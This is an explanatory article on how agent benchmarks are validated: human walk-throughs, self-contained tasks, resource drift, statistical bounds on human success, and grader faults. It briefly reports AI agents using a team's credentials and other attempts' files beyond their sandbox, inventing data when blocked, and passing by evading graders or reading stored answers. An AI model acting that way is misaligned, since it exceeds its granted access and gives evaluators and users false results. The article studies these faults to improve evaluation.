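The first nine tasks work for someone with an internet connection, so a clean machine isn't enough. The replay also needs the same restrictions as the agent. *SkillsInjector* (2026) reports a larger loss from a similar change of conditions, with 18 of the 87 tasks in SkillsBench, another agent benchmark, not reproducible offline in containers.

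A replay does not test the instruction, because the script already contains the solution. If the solution relies on a detail that the instruction leaves out, the replay passes anyway.

Replaying a correct solution can also miss a grader that accepts too much. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a faulty container build for the task overfull-hbox left the grader without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong outputs. A correct solution would probably have passed too, so a replay would not have revealed the fault. Buchanan and colleagues found that agents' pass rate on this task fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair.

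Builders can learn more from a replay if the script comes from the newcomer's recorded commands instead of the author's solution, because it then tests steps that someone worked out using only the instruction.

### What GitTaskBench leaves unreported

GitTaskBench appeared as a preprint in August 2025, and Ni and colleagues published a shorter version in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. The conference version describes the completeness verification in the same way as the preprint. QuantaAlpha's *Dataset Card for GitTaskBench*, the project's public description of its data, adds the grading commands but no records of the human checks. These documents leave out four things that a reader would need in order to judge the validation:

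- How many people checked each task. Five people validated the benchmark, but that could mean five attempts per task or one.
- How many first attempts failed, and why. A task that worked immediately and one that worked after a day of repairs both count towards the same 100%.
- How many repositories the team rejected. Without this number, nobody can tell how unusual the 18 survivors are.
- Logs of the checks, with the commands, package versions and machines. Another team needs these to repeat a walk-through or to find out what has changed since.

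The dataset card does not list exact versions, which also leaves some doubt about which version of each repository the experts checked. QuantaAlpha describes each task as tied to a "fixed" repository, but warns that tasks may become less relevant if repositories change. In one attempt in the paper, the agent reads the NeuroKit repository from a folder inside the benchmark, so agents probably worked on stored copies that later changes on GitHub would not affect.

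Later papers can easily repeat the word "validated" without these details. *EnvX* (2025), which presents a system for turning repositories into agents, cites GitTaskBench's "54 human-validated tasks" and its evaluation procedure as reasons to trust the assessment.

*FACET* reports more completely, with a count for every stage of its automatic task generation. Of 7,446 candidate tasks that entered validation, 2,856 (38%) passed at the first attempt, another 3,222 passed after repairs, and 1,368 never passed. More than half of the 6,078 tasks in the final set had needed repair, which the size of the final set alone would not show. These rates come from AI-generated tasks, so they don't indicate how many of GitTaskBench's hand-picked repositories failed at first.

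*Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write whole repositories from scratch, keeps better records. Other teams can rebuild its environments from public containers and locked package lists, without the builders' private files. It also saves the grader's log, the agent's log, and the model and software versions for each attempt. Similar records of a human walk-through would supply most of what GitTaskBench leaves out.

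## Making a task self-contained when resources are gated or disappear

A person may complete a task only because a saved login gave them access to a file, or because a download link still worked that week. Builders guard against both problems by making the task self-contained, which means that everything needed for success is either in the task package (the repository, container, data and anything else they distribute) or guaranteed to stay reachable. Most web addresses have no such guarantee, because nobody has promised to keep them online. Builders can provide one by, for example, hosting a dataset on the benchmark's own server.

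Three other properties are easy to mistake for this one:

- Runnable today: a person can complete the task now. If the PDF task told the agent to download the report from a ministry's website, it would work until the ministry moved the file.
- Reproducible later: the same steps give the same result at a later date. A task can have all its files and still lack this property. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, describe a CORE-Bench question whose answer changes if the agent uses Python 3.12 and newer libraries instead of the original Python 3.6.
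- Publicly available: anyone can obtain the resource. A public file can vanish, while a private one can be safe inside the package.

A resource is gated if people need an account, a token (a password for programs), permission or payment to reach it. Benchmark builders disagree about whether a free account counts as a gate. When Nadgir and colleagues chose papers for a study of people reproducing published results, they treated data as available only if people could download it without registering.

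### What GitTaskBench adds to a repository

During their completeness verification, Ni and colleagues added gated files to the repository and copied essential external instructions into the README (inlining). Suppose a README tells users to request the model weights through a form and follow the setup steps on a wiki. After the repair, the repository includes the weights and the README includes the steps, so an agent can no longer fail because of a rejected request or a missing wiki page.

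Ni and colleagues describe the resulting information as "completely self-contained", but the tasks can still depend on downloaded software. Agents install packages with pip, which normally fetches them from an online index, and the task prompt includes instructions to look for model files and download any that are missing. A task can therefore break if the index or a download server goes offline.

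Inlining can also make a task easier than intended. Someone copying a long wiki page may drop the irrelevant parts and correct a wrong command, which gives the agent better instructions than ordinary users get. The effect could be large, since curated documentation clearly helped people in the computational social science study. Copying the text unchanged, with its source and date, avoids most of this problem.

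### Four options and their costs

Builders who find a gated resource can bundle it with the task, supply an access token, host a mirror (a copy on a server they control) or exclude the task.

| Option | Licence terms | Storage and upkeep | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle the files | Builders need the right to redistribute them | Every copy of the benchmark grows | The agent doesn't have to find or download anything |
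| Supply a token | The provider may forbid sharing an account | Little storage, but tokens expire and some services charge | The agent downloads the files but does not apply for access |
| Host a mirror | Builders need the right to redistribute the files | One stored copy and a server to maintain | The agent downloads the files from a different address |
| Exclude the task | No permission needed | Nothing to store | The benchmark under-represents work with restricted resources |

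Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) bundled the data for the 111 tasks in *ReplicationBench*, which are based on 20 astrophysics papers. They combined public archive data with private data from the papers' authors, and sought permission to use every paper. They downloaded the datasets in advance "to reduce uninteresting technical hurdles". In one task, the agent counts the stars that meet four conditions in a table from Gaia, a space telescope. The table is bundled, so the task tests whether the agent can select the right stars, but not whether it can get the data from the archive. Ye and colleagues also left out papers whose methodological contribution included collecting the data, because bundling would have done that work for the agent.

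Benchmark builders need to check that they have the right to redistribute each file. For *XStack*, a benchmark where agents move AI repositories to a different framework and type of chip, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) read each licence from the repository's LICENSE file instead of relying on GitHub's label. A permissive licence for the code may not cover the data or the model weights.

A package can also contain files that reveal the answer. Nadgir and colleagues found that in 20 of 45 tasks in the hardest version of CORE-Bench, an agent could get the answer from an existing file with little or no work. Builders who bundle a repository therefore need to check for old outputs as well as missing inputs.

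*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate machine learning papers from scratch, and its rules call for developers to give agents keys for the online services they need. In the paper's own experiments, agents received a key for Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, and an OpenAI key with $1,000 of credit. A key doesn't help if a file is taken offline. Developers also need to keep their own credentials out of agents' reach. While developing XStack, Cai and colleagues found that agents that got stuck sometimes read files left by other attempts or used the team's credentials. The team tightened the sandbox and reran three affected attempts.

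Mirroring files can help even when they are not gated. *Self-Harness* (2026), a study of scaffolds that improve themselves, mirrored some of the files that Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks download from reliable but slow servers, so that network delays would not count as agent failures. It excluded tasks whose resources could not be reached reliably and tasks that needed input types the scaffold did not support. Its main set had 64 tasks, while the full benchmark has 89, so scores on the two are not directly comparable.

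Wang and colleagues also chose exclusion for DeployBench, where all code and required assets had to be public. XStack requires data that people can obtain anonymously. Starace and colleagues were slightly more flexible, keeping a paper with an inaccessible or fast-changing dependency if they could replace or drop that part and still have an interesting task. Exclusion takes little work and is legally safe, but it can remove most of a field from a benchmark. For example, medical research often uses patient records that are available only with approval.

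### How tasks drift after release

An open resource can also change or disappear. Drift is a change outside the task package that affects whether an agent can complete the task or how hard the task is.

Siegel and colleagues ran every CORE-Bench capsule three times before release. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published in December 2025, reports that the benchmark's team removed one task because its code needed a dataset from a dead web address. The human check was presumably correct at the time. Capsules normally include their data, but this one depended on a download, which a run with the network switched off would have revealed. Nadgir and colleagues later counted four unsolvable tasks, caused by missing data, packages or libraries, and by results that varied between runs.

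A changed web page can break a task without producing the error message that a dead link usually would. Six GitTaskBench tasks involve collecting data from websites. One asks for the quotations on quotes.toscrape.com, a site made for practising web scraping, and the grader compares the output with a stored answer file. To pass, the agent needs an F1 score of at least 0.95, which combines precision (the share of the agent's entries that are correct) and recall (the share of the expected entries that it found). If the site replaced one quotation in ten, a perfect extraction would have a precision and recall of 0.90 and would fail. A practice site may stay the same for years, but a similar task built on a news site could break within a day.

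A website can also become harder to use while its content stays the same. CORE-Bench gives the example of sites adding CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors.

*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026), a study of the stored instructions that agents reuse, lists eight kinds of drift:

- changed web addresses
- new versions
- changed configuration
- changes to an API, the interface through which programs call a service
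- deprecated features
- changed data formats
- changed authentication
- updated dependencies

The list is useful for inspecting a task's outside resources. But the study's test set also includes harmless changes, such as an alternative address for the same page or a software patch that breaks nothing, so alerting maintainers to every difference would waste their time. Rerunning the reference solution is more informative because it shows whether a change affects the task.

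### Frozen and live environments

The checklist by Zhu and colleagues has four items that deal with these problems:

1. State the correct versions of tools and packages in the prompt.
2. Make sure that outside services are available and that their rate limits, the caps on how many requests a user can send, don't block agents. Such limits had prevented agents from completing tasks in WebArena.
3. Detect interruptions to these services and stop the evaluation, so that an outage isn't mistaken for a failure by the agent.
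4. Make the environment fully reproducible and freeze it at release. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on websites that keep changing.

Pinning a version records which package the task needs, but the package can still disappear from the index, so builders also have to store the package itself or the finished container. Pinning the repository is not enough either, because it fixes only the code. Cai and colleagues tie each XStack repository to one commit, a saved state of its code, but agents still install every package and fetch the data themselves.

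The scaffold can also change after a task is frozen. Nadgir and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with two versions of OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, and accuracy was about 40% higher with the older one.

*TimeWarp* (2026), which tests agents on several versions of the same websites, notes that earlier benchmarks' container copies needed substantial storage for each site and that keeping multiple versions was costly. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of web research, uses the live web rather than frozen copies. Most of its tasks ask for information without requiring a particular site, and its grader checks only the final answer, which may change over time. The team promises to review the tasks periodically and update or replace any seriously affected by website changes. This approach works when several sites can supply the answer, but not when a repository needs a specific weights file.

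Some builders leave software drift in the task on purpose. DeployBench agents all start from Ubuntu 22.04, and old code often has to be adapted to modern compilers and libraries. Five of the ten older repositories needed such repairs, compared with three of the 41 newer ones. This work is part of what the benchmark measures, and a frozen container with old libraries would have removed much of it. But the tasks may get harder as libraries change, so scores from 2026 and 2028 may not be comparable.

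### When getting access is part of the job

Suppose a benchmark task asks an agent to rerun a published model on hospital scans. The code is public, but to get the scans a researcher has to register, take a course, sign a data-use agreement and wait a week for approval. If the agreement forbids sharing, the builders can't bundle or mirror the scans, and they can't provide a shared token because approval is given to a named person. A validator who already has approval might finish the task in an afternoon without noticing the access requirements.

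The builders could still make the task self-contained by packaging it with artificial scans and a mock application website. The agent would have to find the form, fill it in and ask a person to sign the agreement. A self-contained task can therefore keep its gate, as long as the builders control it. But the mock website would test only the steps they thought to imitate, and the model might behave differently on artificial scans.

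Most benchmark builders remove barriers to access. Starace and colleagues say that obtaining online accounts is "not part of the skillset we intend to assess". Access also often depends on the applicant's employer, country or ability to pay, so two evaluators could get different scores for the same agent. Without these barriers, a failure is more likely to reflect how well the agent used the repository.

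One reason to keep an obstacle such as a registration page in the task is that users want the whole job done, and an agent that gets stuck there leaves them with no result. Agents may also respond badly when they are blocked, like the GitTaskBench agent that invented data when it could not reach a website. A benchmark with no gates provides fewer chances to observe this behaviour.

Removing access gates is the better default for a benchmark about using repositories, provided that the builders limit their claims accordingly. GitTaskBench removes them but still leaves installation, the largest source of failures, to the agent. A high score would show that an agent can use a repository once it has the files, but not that it can get them.

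Zhu and colleagues ask builders to state which ability they measure, describe how they dealt with known limitations and give evidence of the effect on scores. For gated or changeable resources, a builder should publish:

- the address, version and licence of every outside resource, and the date when someone last reached it
- every file or passage added to the repository
- the credentials that agents received, and what a new user would have to do to get them
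- the number of candidate tasks excluded because of access
- the number of attempts that outages interrupted, and how these were scored

Where the terms allow it, the builder can also run the same tasks twice, once with the gated files supplied and once with only the original links, and publish both scores. Cai and colleagues make a similar comparison for missing information about what will be graded. XStack agents passed 21% of their attempts when they didn't know which experiment the grader would check. Agents that failed then received the details of that experiment and could revise one script, which raised the overall pass rate to 31%.

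## What one human success proves about a task

When an agent fails a task that a person has completed, it is natural to blame the agent. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A person completed the task.
2. The agent has the same information, environment and permissions as that person.
3. The result is repeatable, so the same work would succeed again.
4. Therefore the task can be done, and the agent's failure reflects the agent.

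Having someone do the task directly checks only the first premise, and even that check can go wrong.

### Whether the person did the same task

The Terminal-Bench (2026) notes on version 2.1 describe a fault in the query-optimize task. The instruction asked for PostgreSQL, but the tests expected output for Spark SQL, a different database language. A person who followed the instruction could write a good PostgreSQL query, consider the task done and still fail the tests. They could pass if they had read the tests and written for Spark SQL, but that was not the task the agent received. A record of a human success therefore needs to include the instruction the person saw, whether they had seen the tests, and the grader's verdict.

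The task may also change after the person finishes it. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench introduced a numbering rule for such changes. If the maintainers alter the prompt, data, tools or agent's resources, evaluators must rerun their agents, but if only the grader changes, they can regrade the old outputs. The same rule would suit human attempts, because a success under an old instruction doesn't show that a person can complete the task under a new one.

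### Information and the curse of knowledge

The person who wrote a task knows far more about it than the instruction contains. This causes a bias that *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) named the "curse of knowledge". In its experiments, better-informed people could not ignore what they knew when judging what less-informed people would think, even when ignoring it was in their interest. Market forces reduced the bias by only about half, so care and good incentives may not be enough to remove it.

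Elizabeth Newton demonstrated something similar at Stanford by having people tap out the rhythm of a famous song for a listener. Tappers typically expected listeners to recognise about half of the songs, but listeners recognised about 3%, because they heard only the taps and not the melody in the tapper's head.

Task authors can also fill in steps that their instructions leave out, without noticing. Tu and colleagues found several cases in BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks. One instruction asked for a comparison of gene activity in patients and controls, but the reference program also adjusted for sex. Another asked for all genes whose activity differed significantly, but the reference program first removed two samples that the instruction never mentioned. Domain experts who reviewed the tasks again did not flag the unmentioned removal, though all five AI models in the audit did. An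 author repeating the task by hand would probably drop the two samples without thinking and get the expected answer, while an agent would keep them and fail.

Even a newcomer to the task may share its author's assumptions if both work in the same field. Bercovich describes a recurring dispute in which a reviewer calls a task underspecified and the author replies that the missing detail is standard in the field. He suggests requiring the author to cite an authoritative source. Another option is to add the disputed detail to the instruction and run the agents again. If they now pass easily, that detail was all they were missing.

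Some unstated assumptions are harmless. Bercovich recalls an AI reviewer that called an instruction insufficient because a test assumed that a person was less than three metres tall. An unstated assumption is a fault when a competent reader could not infer it from the instruction, the files or common knowledge in the field.

### A workstation and a fresh container

Suppose a validator checks a speech-transcription task on a computer they have used for years. The program needs model weights, and the library that loads them finds a copy that another project left in a hidden cache folder. The transcript appears within a minute. In a fresh container, that folder is empty, so the same command tries to download the weights. If the download address no longer works, the agent fails at a step the validator never noticed. The table lists other differences that could affect this task.

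| | Validator's workstation | Agent's container |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Already in a cache folder | The agent has to download them |
| Audio converter | Present from an earlier project | Missing |
| Account | Saved login for the hosting site | No login |
| Memory | Plenty, with room for brief peaks | The system stops the program at a fixed limit |
| Time | The validator can leave it running overnight | The scaffold cancels slow commands |

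The memory limit alone can decide whether a correct approach works. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes bn-fit-modify, a Terminal-Bench task on fitting a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science. This works with generous memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch using only Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. A person who validated the task on a large workstation could use either approach and would not learn that the first fails in a container with a tight limit.

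Anthropic ran all of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one Claude model under six resource settings. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strictest setting to 0.5% with no limit, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. But raising resources to as much as about three times the specified amount did not change the success rate significantly, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. When an agent fails a task that a person completed on a different machine, the difference between the machines is therefore worth investigating, but it does not explain every failure.

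Human experts and agents can have different permissions even on identical machines. The standard prompt of SWE-agent, one of the scaffolds in GitTaskBench, included an instruction not to install any packages, because its developers had designed it for repairing code in environments already set up. Ni and colleagues deleted that instruction. If they had kept it, their experts could have installed whatever a repository needed, while the agents would have been instructed not to.

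Some evaluators cannot recreate a task's environment. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems.

### How much repetition it takes

A person may succeed because a slow server happened to respond, or because a program with random behaviour happened to give a good result. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n successes in n attempts is then pⁿ. The 95% lower confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

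p = 0.05^(1/n)

After one success in one attempt, the bound is 5%. A single success is too little evidence to rule out, at the usual standard, that the task fails 19 times out of 20, though this doesn't mean it probably does. After three successes in three attempts the bound is about 37%, and after ten in ten it is 74%. Reaching 95% takes 59 successes without a failure.

In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of passing three in a row. Likewise, a task whose download fails one time in four has about a 42% chance of passing the three validation runs that Siegel and colleagues used for CORE-Bench.

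The formula uses only the count. Software usually behaves the same way each time, so a validator who knows that a task has fixed files, no randomness and no network access can reasonably be more confident than 5% after one run. The formula can also give too high a figure, because it assumes that attempts are independent. A person's second attempt benefits from the first. Three runs on one machine in one afternoon use the same cached files and website versions, so they are weak evidence of how the task will behave on another machine or next year.

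Repeated runs expose unstable tasks. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system that generates graders for agent tasks, reports running software-repair tasks three times with their reference solutions. Two tasks from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, got different verdicts on different runs and were excluded, leaving 138. Bercovich says that a grader should produce no failures in hundreds of reruns. By the formula, 300 clean runs would put the lower bound at 99%. That many runs is practical for a script, but few builders could pay people to do the same task 300 times.

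### When success is the condition of entry

GitTaskBench's 100% human success rate covers 54 tasks, which sounds like much stronger evidence than one success. If 54 tasks drawn at random from some large collection had all succeeded at the first attempt, it would be. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of failing tasks in that collection would be

1 − 0.05^(1/54) ≈ 5.4%

The calculation does not apply to GitTaskBench, which required human success before admitting a task. When builders repair or drop tasks until people succeed on all that remain, the final success rate is 100% whether people could do 90% of the original candidates or 10%. The rate follows from the admission rule, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such tasks work.

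Even without selection, a bound of 5.4% would be too low for GitTaskBench, where three tasks usually share one installation. In the extreme case where tasks from the same repository always succeed or fail together, there are only 18 independent results, and the bound rises to about 15%.

Selection also lets unreliable tasks through. Imagine 100 candidate tasks, of which 50 always work and 50 work half the time. The builders try each one and keep it if the attempt succeeds. They keep about 75 tasks with a perfect human record, but if people tried those tasks again, only 83% of the attempts would succeed on average. The outcome depends heavily on how the builders treat repeated attempts:

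| Rule for keeping a task | Tasks kept, on average | Human rate at entry | Expected rate on a new attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, which succeeds | 75 | 100% | 83% |
| At least one success in up to three attempts | 94 | 100% | 77% |
| Three successes in three attempts | 56 | 100% | 94% |

The final set is more reliable when people must succeed repeatedly at a task than when they can retry until something works. A reader who sees only "100%" cannot tell which rule the builders used.

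Builders often also select tasks that agents fail, since a benchmark that agents already pass is of little use. This can favour faulty tasks as well as hard ones. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines the production records of Terminal-Bench 3, including 555 submissions that were closed without being accepted. Agents passed an average of 64% of their attempts on tasks rejected as too easy, but only 17% on ambiguous or underspecified tasks and 18% on broken or unstable ones. An AI model assigned the reasons for rejection from the review discussions, so the categories are approximate. A human check that relies on the author's own success will not remove the ambiguous tasks, because the author knows what the instruction was supposed to mean.

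A benchmark should leave out or repair tasks that nobody can do. Reporting the repairs makes the final rate easier to interpret. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-service tasks with emotional users, reports that a manual review of all 580 evaluation tasks found 101 that needed correction before inclusion. About one task in six therefore had a fault that earlier automatic checks had not removed.

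### Three meanings of "possible"

A claim that a task is possible can mean any of the following:

- Possible: someone, with whatever knowledge and equipment they like, can produce an output that meets the requirements.
- Possible from the given information: someone can do so using only the instruction, the files and any sources that the agent can reach.
- Possible within the agent's limits: someone can do so from that information and also within the agent's time, memory, network access and permissions.

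Each meaning is more demanding than the one before. Bercovich gives the example of an encryption task whose reference solution includes the key. The task is possible for its author, but it is not possible from the given information if nothing in the instruction or the files leads to the key.

Time limits can separate the last two meanings. The experts in GitTaskBench needed up to three hours for a repository. When Ni and colleagues ran the OpenHands scaffold with GPT-4o on the tasks, it passed 13.0% with a limit of 120 seconds per step and 35.2% with a limit of 1,200 seconds. Many of the failures under the shorter limit therefore did not show that the model lacked the necessary skills. The size of the effect is uncertain because other settings mattered too. With 600 seconds per step, the pass rate was 14.8% under the default limit on the number of steps and 33.3% under a limit of 30 steps.

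How generous a task's limits should be depends partly on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Bercovich holds that someone who knows exactly what to do should be able to finish within them. By that standard, bn-fit-modify is possible even with little memory because the lean approach fits, although an agent that starts with the usual packages will fail. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed much of this uncertainty by giving every task an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach.

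A success on a well-equipped workstation supports only the first meaning. A success by a newcomer who works from the instruction alone can support the second, and the third requires someone to work inside the agent's container under its limits. *τ-Emotion-Bench* includes a similar check, in which a person took the agent's place and used its tools to complete selected tasks that the tested models had failed in every trial. This focuses human effort on the tasks most likely to be faulty, but the result covers only the selected tasks.

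### What a replayed reference solution adds

Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents recommends creating a known working output for each task that passes all the graders, and says that this "proves that the task is solvable". That is true for the first meaning of "possible", but whether it is true for the others depends on what the builders replay. If they copy a finished file into the container, they test the grader but not the software. If they use a script that installs the repository, runs it and produces the file, they also test the software, the environment, the memory and the time limit. A person's success on a workstation doesn't show that the task can be done in that environment or within those limits.

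Replaying the reference solution still does not test the instruction, but reading the script can reveal gaps in the instruction. For tasks that involve finding a fault, Bercovich wants the reference solution to run the commands an investigator would run before applying the fix. A script that goes straight to the fix may depend on something only the author knows.

A reference solution also shows only one way to complete a task. In *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, the median overlap between the commands in agents' successful attempts and those in the reference solution was only 21.4% (commands that appear in both, divided by commands that appear in either). The grader accepted the agents' approaches, but replaying the reference solution could not have shown in advance that it would, or that the container had enough memory for them. Terminal-Bench found eight tasks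 in version 2.0 where at least one valid approach could not finish consistently within the allotted resources.

Those eight were among the 28 tasks that needed repair, although *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the whole set as human-verified, with a reference solution for every task. Agents had never solved several of the 28 before the repairs, and afterwards no task in the benchmark remained unsolved.

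The audit by Lue Chee Lip and colleagues shows how far replays can help to interpret a score of zero. They studied the 125 tasks in the Terminal-Bench 3 records that no agent had honestly passed:

- In 14, the reference solution itself failed.
- In 8, infrastructure problems caused at least half of the failures.
- In 4, there was evidence that agents could pass only by getting around the grader.
- In 21, the records did not show whether the task could be done.
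- The other 78 had a working reference solution and none of these problems.

The tasks pipeline-tied-weights and iron-codex both appear on a leaderboard as 0%, but only the iron-codex score is evidence about the agents. All 18 attempts at pipeline-tied-weights ended in infrastructure failures before the agent had done any substantial work. Agents failed iron-codex 33 times, but the reference solution passed and infrastructure did not cause most of the failures.

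For 53 of the 78 tasks, the records contain a single run of the reference solution, so the count alone supports a lower bound of only 5%. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also warn that a working reference does not show where the agents failed. An agent may spend most of its attempt installing dependencies and never reach the problem the task was meant to pose.

### How strongly a success counts

Agents' results also vary between attempts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they chose. The uncertainty is much greater for a single task. If an agent fails its only attempt, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 95%. One human success and one agent failure are therefore compatible with the agent being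 as reliable as the person.

One genuine human success is good evidence that a task is possible, but it is weak evidence against most other faults, because the person would have been almost as likely to succeed with the fault present. A task's author will probably pass even if the instruction omits a file name, and a validator with cached weights will pass even if the download is broken. The success becomes stronger evidence against such a fault only when the person works under conditions in which the fault would have stopped them.

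## Whether the grader recognises a correct output

A person who works in the agent's container and under its limits can still miss faults in the grader, because their run tests it on only one output. The grader may reject other correct outputs or accept wrong ones.

### Four further trials

Builders can test the grader by running it on outputs whose correct verdict they already know. The table shows four such tests for the PDF task.

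| Trial | Example | Right verdict | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different correct solution | The same tables, made with another library, with 1200.0 for 1200 | Pass | The grader accepts only the reference's format |
| A near miss | All the tables, with one column shifted | Fail | The grader checks too little |
| An empty answer | No file, or a file with only column headings | Fail | An agent can pass without doing anything |
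| Repeated grading | The same file, graded 20 times | The same each time | The verdict depends on timing or chance |

Correct solutions that differ from the reference solution are the hardest to get, because a builder who has just written the reference tends to think of variations on it. A second validator who hasn't seen the reference is a better source. Near misses are easy to make, since a script can delete a row or swap two columns in the reference output.

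Grading the same output repeatedly, rather than repeating the task, means that any change in the verdict comes from the grader. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* mentions SWE-bench Verified as a benchmark that had tests with this kind of instability.

The checklist by Zhu and colleagues adds a useful near miss, a response that lists every possible answer. A grader that only searches for the right phrase will accept this response.

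If ten different correct outputs all pass, the false-failure rate could still be as high as 26%, according to the formula for repeated successes. That formula assumes a random sample, but builders can choose outputs that target likely faults, so ten well-chosen trials may be more informative than the figure implies.

### CORE-Bench's prediction intervals

CORE-Bench's grader checks numerical answers against the prediction interval introduced earlier:

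mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Suppose the three manual runs gave accuracies of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82. The mean is 0.81 and the standard deviation s is 0.01. With n = 3, t is 4.303 and √(1 + 1/3) is 1.155, so the margin is 4.303 × 0.01 × 1.155 ≈ 0.050. The grader therefore accepts any accuracy from 0.760 to 0.860.

That range is wide enough that an agent that tested the model on the wrong dataset and got 0.77 would pass. Ten runs with the same standard deviation would narrow it to 0.786–0.834.

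The rule also rejects some correct work. By design, about one correct run in 20 falls outside the interval. A task can have up to eight questions, and Siegel and colleagues count it as solved only if every answer is right. If the answers to three questions varied independently, about 14% of correct attempts would fail.

If all three runs gave exactly 0.81, the standard deviation is zero and the interval contains only 0.81. An answer of 0.8100000001, which a different processor or library version might produce, is marked wrong. So is 0.8097, if the builders took the expected answer from a figure that rounds it. Such cases are common because most answers in CORE-Bench don't vary between runs.

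Three identical runs don't prove that an answer is fixed. Nadgir and colleagues describe a question about which line in a plot is highest at a certain point. When the team built the benchmark, they ran the script three times and got the same label each time. Later, several agents failed the task without any visible mistake, so the team ran the script twice more and found that the answer could change. If one label comes up in 80% of runs, three runs will all produce it about half the time.

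### The rescoring of December 2025

In December 2025, Nicholas Carlini sent CORE-Bench's team results for Claude Opus 4.5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold and reported several suspected grading errors. Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, describes the team's review in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The team found errors in nine tasks. They read the agent's answers to eight and judged them correct, and removed the ninth because its dataset had gone offline. The agent's score rose from 78% to 95%.

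Some of the errors came from zero-width intervals. In other cases, the question allowed more than one reading, and the agent chose a valid one that the grader did not account for. The agent also often used a correct method that differed slightly from the one the team had in mind.

The agent's high score came more from the new scaffold than from the rescoring. The same model had scored 42% with the team's own scaffold, so the new scaffold added 36 percentage points and the rescoring added 17.

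The rescoring also made scores harder to compare. The benchmark's public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists both an automatic score (77.78%) and a manually validated score (95.5%) for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, but only automatic scores for the other agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same scaffold scored 62.22%, and the grader may have wrongly failed some of its outputs too. The two models are about 16 points apart on automatic scores, but 33 points apart if a reader compares Opus's validated score with Sonnet's automatic one.

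As Kapoor describes it, the review concentrated on the tasks the agent had failed. Regrading failures can only raise a score, so this would not reveal any false passes.

### Why the faults appeared late

Kapoor argues that many of these errors were hard to anticipate before strong agents attempted the benchmark. When the team built it, the best agents scored about 20%, and few got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form.

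A little arithmetic supports this. Let c be the share of outputs that are correct, f the share of correct outputs that the grader fails, and g the share of wrong outputs that it passes. Then:

observed pass rate = c × (1 − f) + (1 − c) × g

Suppose f is 15% and g is 10%. The effect on the score depends on how good the agent is:

| Correct outputs | Lost to false failures | Gained from false passes | Observed pass rate |
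|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 points | 8 points | 25% |
| 95% | 14 points | 0.5 points | 81% |

False failures lower the scores of strong agents most, while false passes mostly raise the scores of weak ones. Benchmark builders can learn a lot about false passes by running an agent that does nothing, but to find false failures they need skilled people or strong agents to produce many correct outputs.

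The two rates also change with the agent, because stronger agents find more unusual solutions and more shortcuts. Nadgir and colleagues report that the shortcuts in CORE-Bench were also hard to notice earlier, because agents kept getting stuck on conflicting package versions.

Still, the team could have caught some of the faults in 2024 without a strong agent. Submitting 0.8100000001 to a grader that expects 0.81 takes a minute. A second person answering the questions from scratch might well have copied an unrounded value from a text file and been marked wrong. Kapoor's argument is more convincing for faults that arise when an agent uses a method the team didn't expect.

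### Checking passes as well as failures

In their June 2026 follow-up, Nadgir and colleagues compared the grades with the records of the agents' attempts. For each attempt, they checked whether the agent had followed a correct process and whether it had made the correct final calculation. When both were right but the grade was "incorrect", they looked for a fault in the question, the expected answer or the grader. When the grade was "correct" but the calculation was wrong, they looked for a shortcut, such as guessing or reading the answer from an existing result file. An agent that ran only the part of the code it needed kept its pass.

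Language models flagged suspicious attempts, and people read the records of all failed tasks and all flagged ones. They were not required to read unflagged passes, so some false passes may remain. Nadgir and colleagues say this kind of analysis is not exhaustive, and they plan to keep updating the benchmark.

Human validators found grading errors in seven tasks and unclear or mistaken questions in three. In one more task, the question asked for the highest value on a figure's vertical axis, but the expected answer was the lowest. Rerunning the code would not have exposed this error, because the code's output was correct.

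The team made four changes to the grader:

- It allows a small tolerance at each end of the interval, using the default settings of a NumPy function for comparing numbers (roughly one part in 100,000).
- It accepts an unrounded result where the expected answer is rounded.
- It treats the logical value true and the word "True" as the same answer.
- It accepts more than one answer to certain questions.

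The first change would rescue 0.8100000001 but not 0.8097, which needs the second.

The last change can let an agent pass by picking a result at random. One question asked for a p-value, but the capsule's results contained three, and the grader now accepts any of them. Rewriting the question to specify one of the three would prevent this without rejecting correct answers. Accepting several answers is easier to defend when they mean the same thing, such as a journal's full name and its abbreviation.

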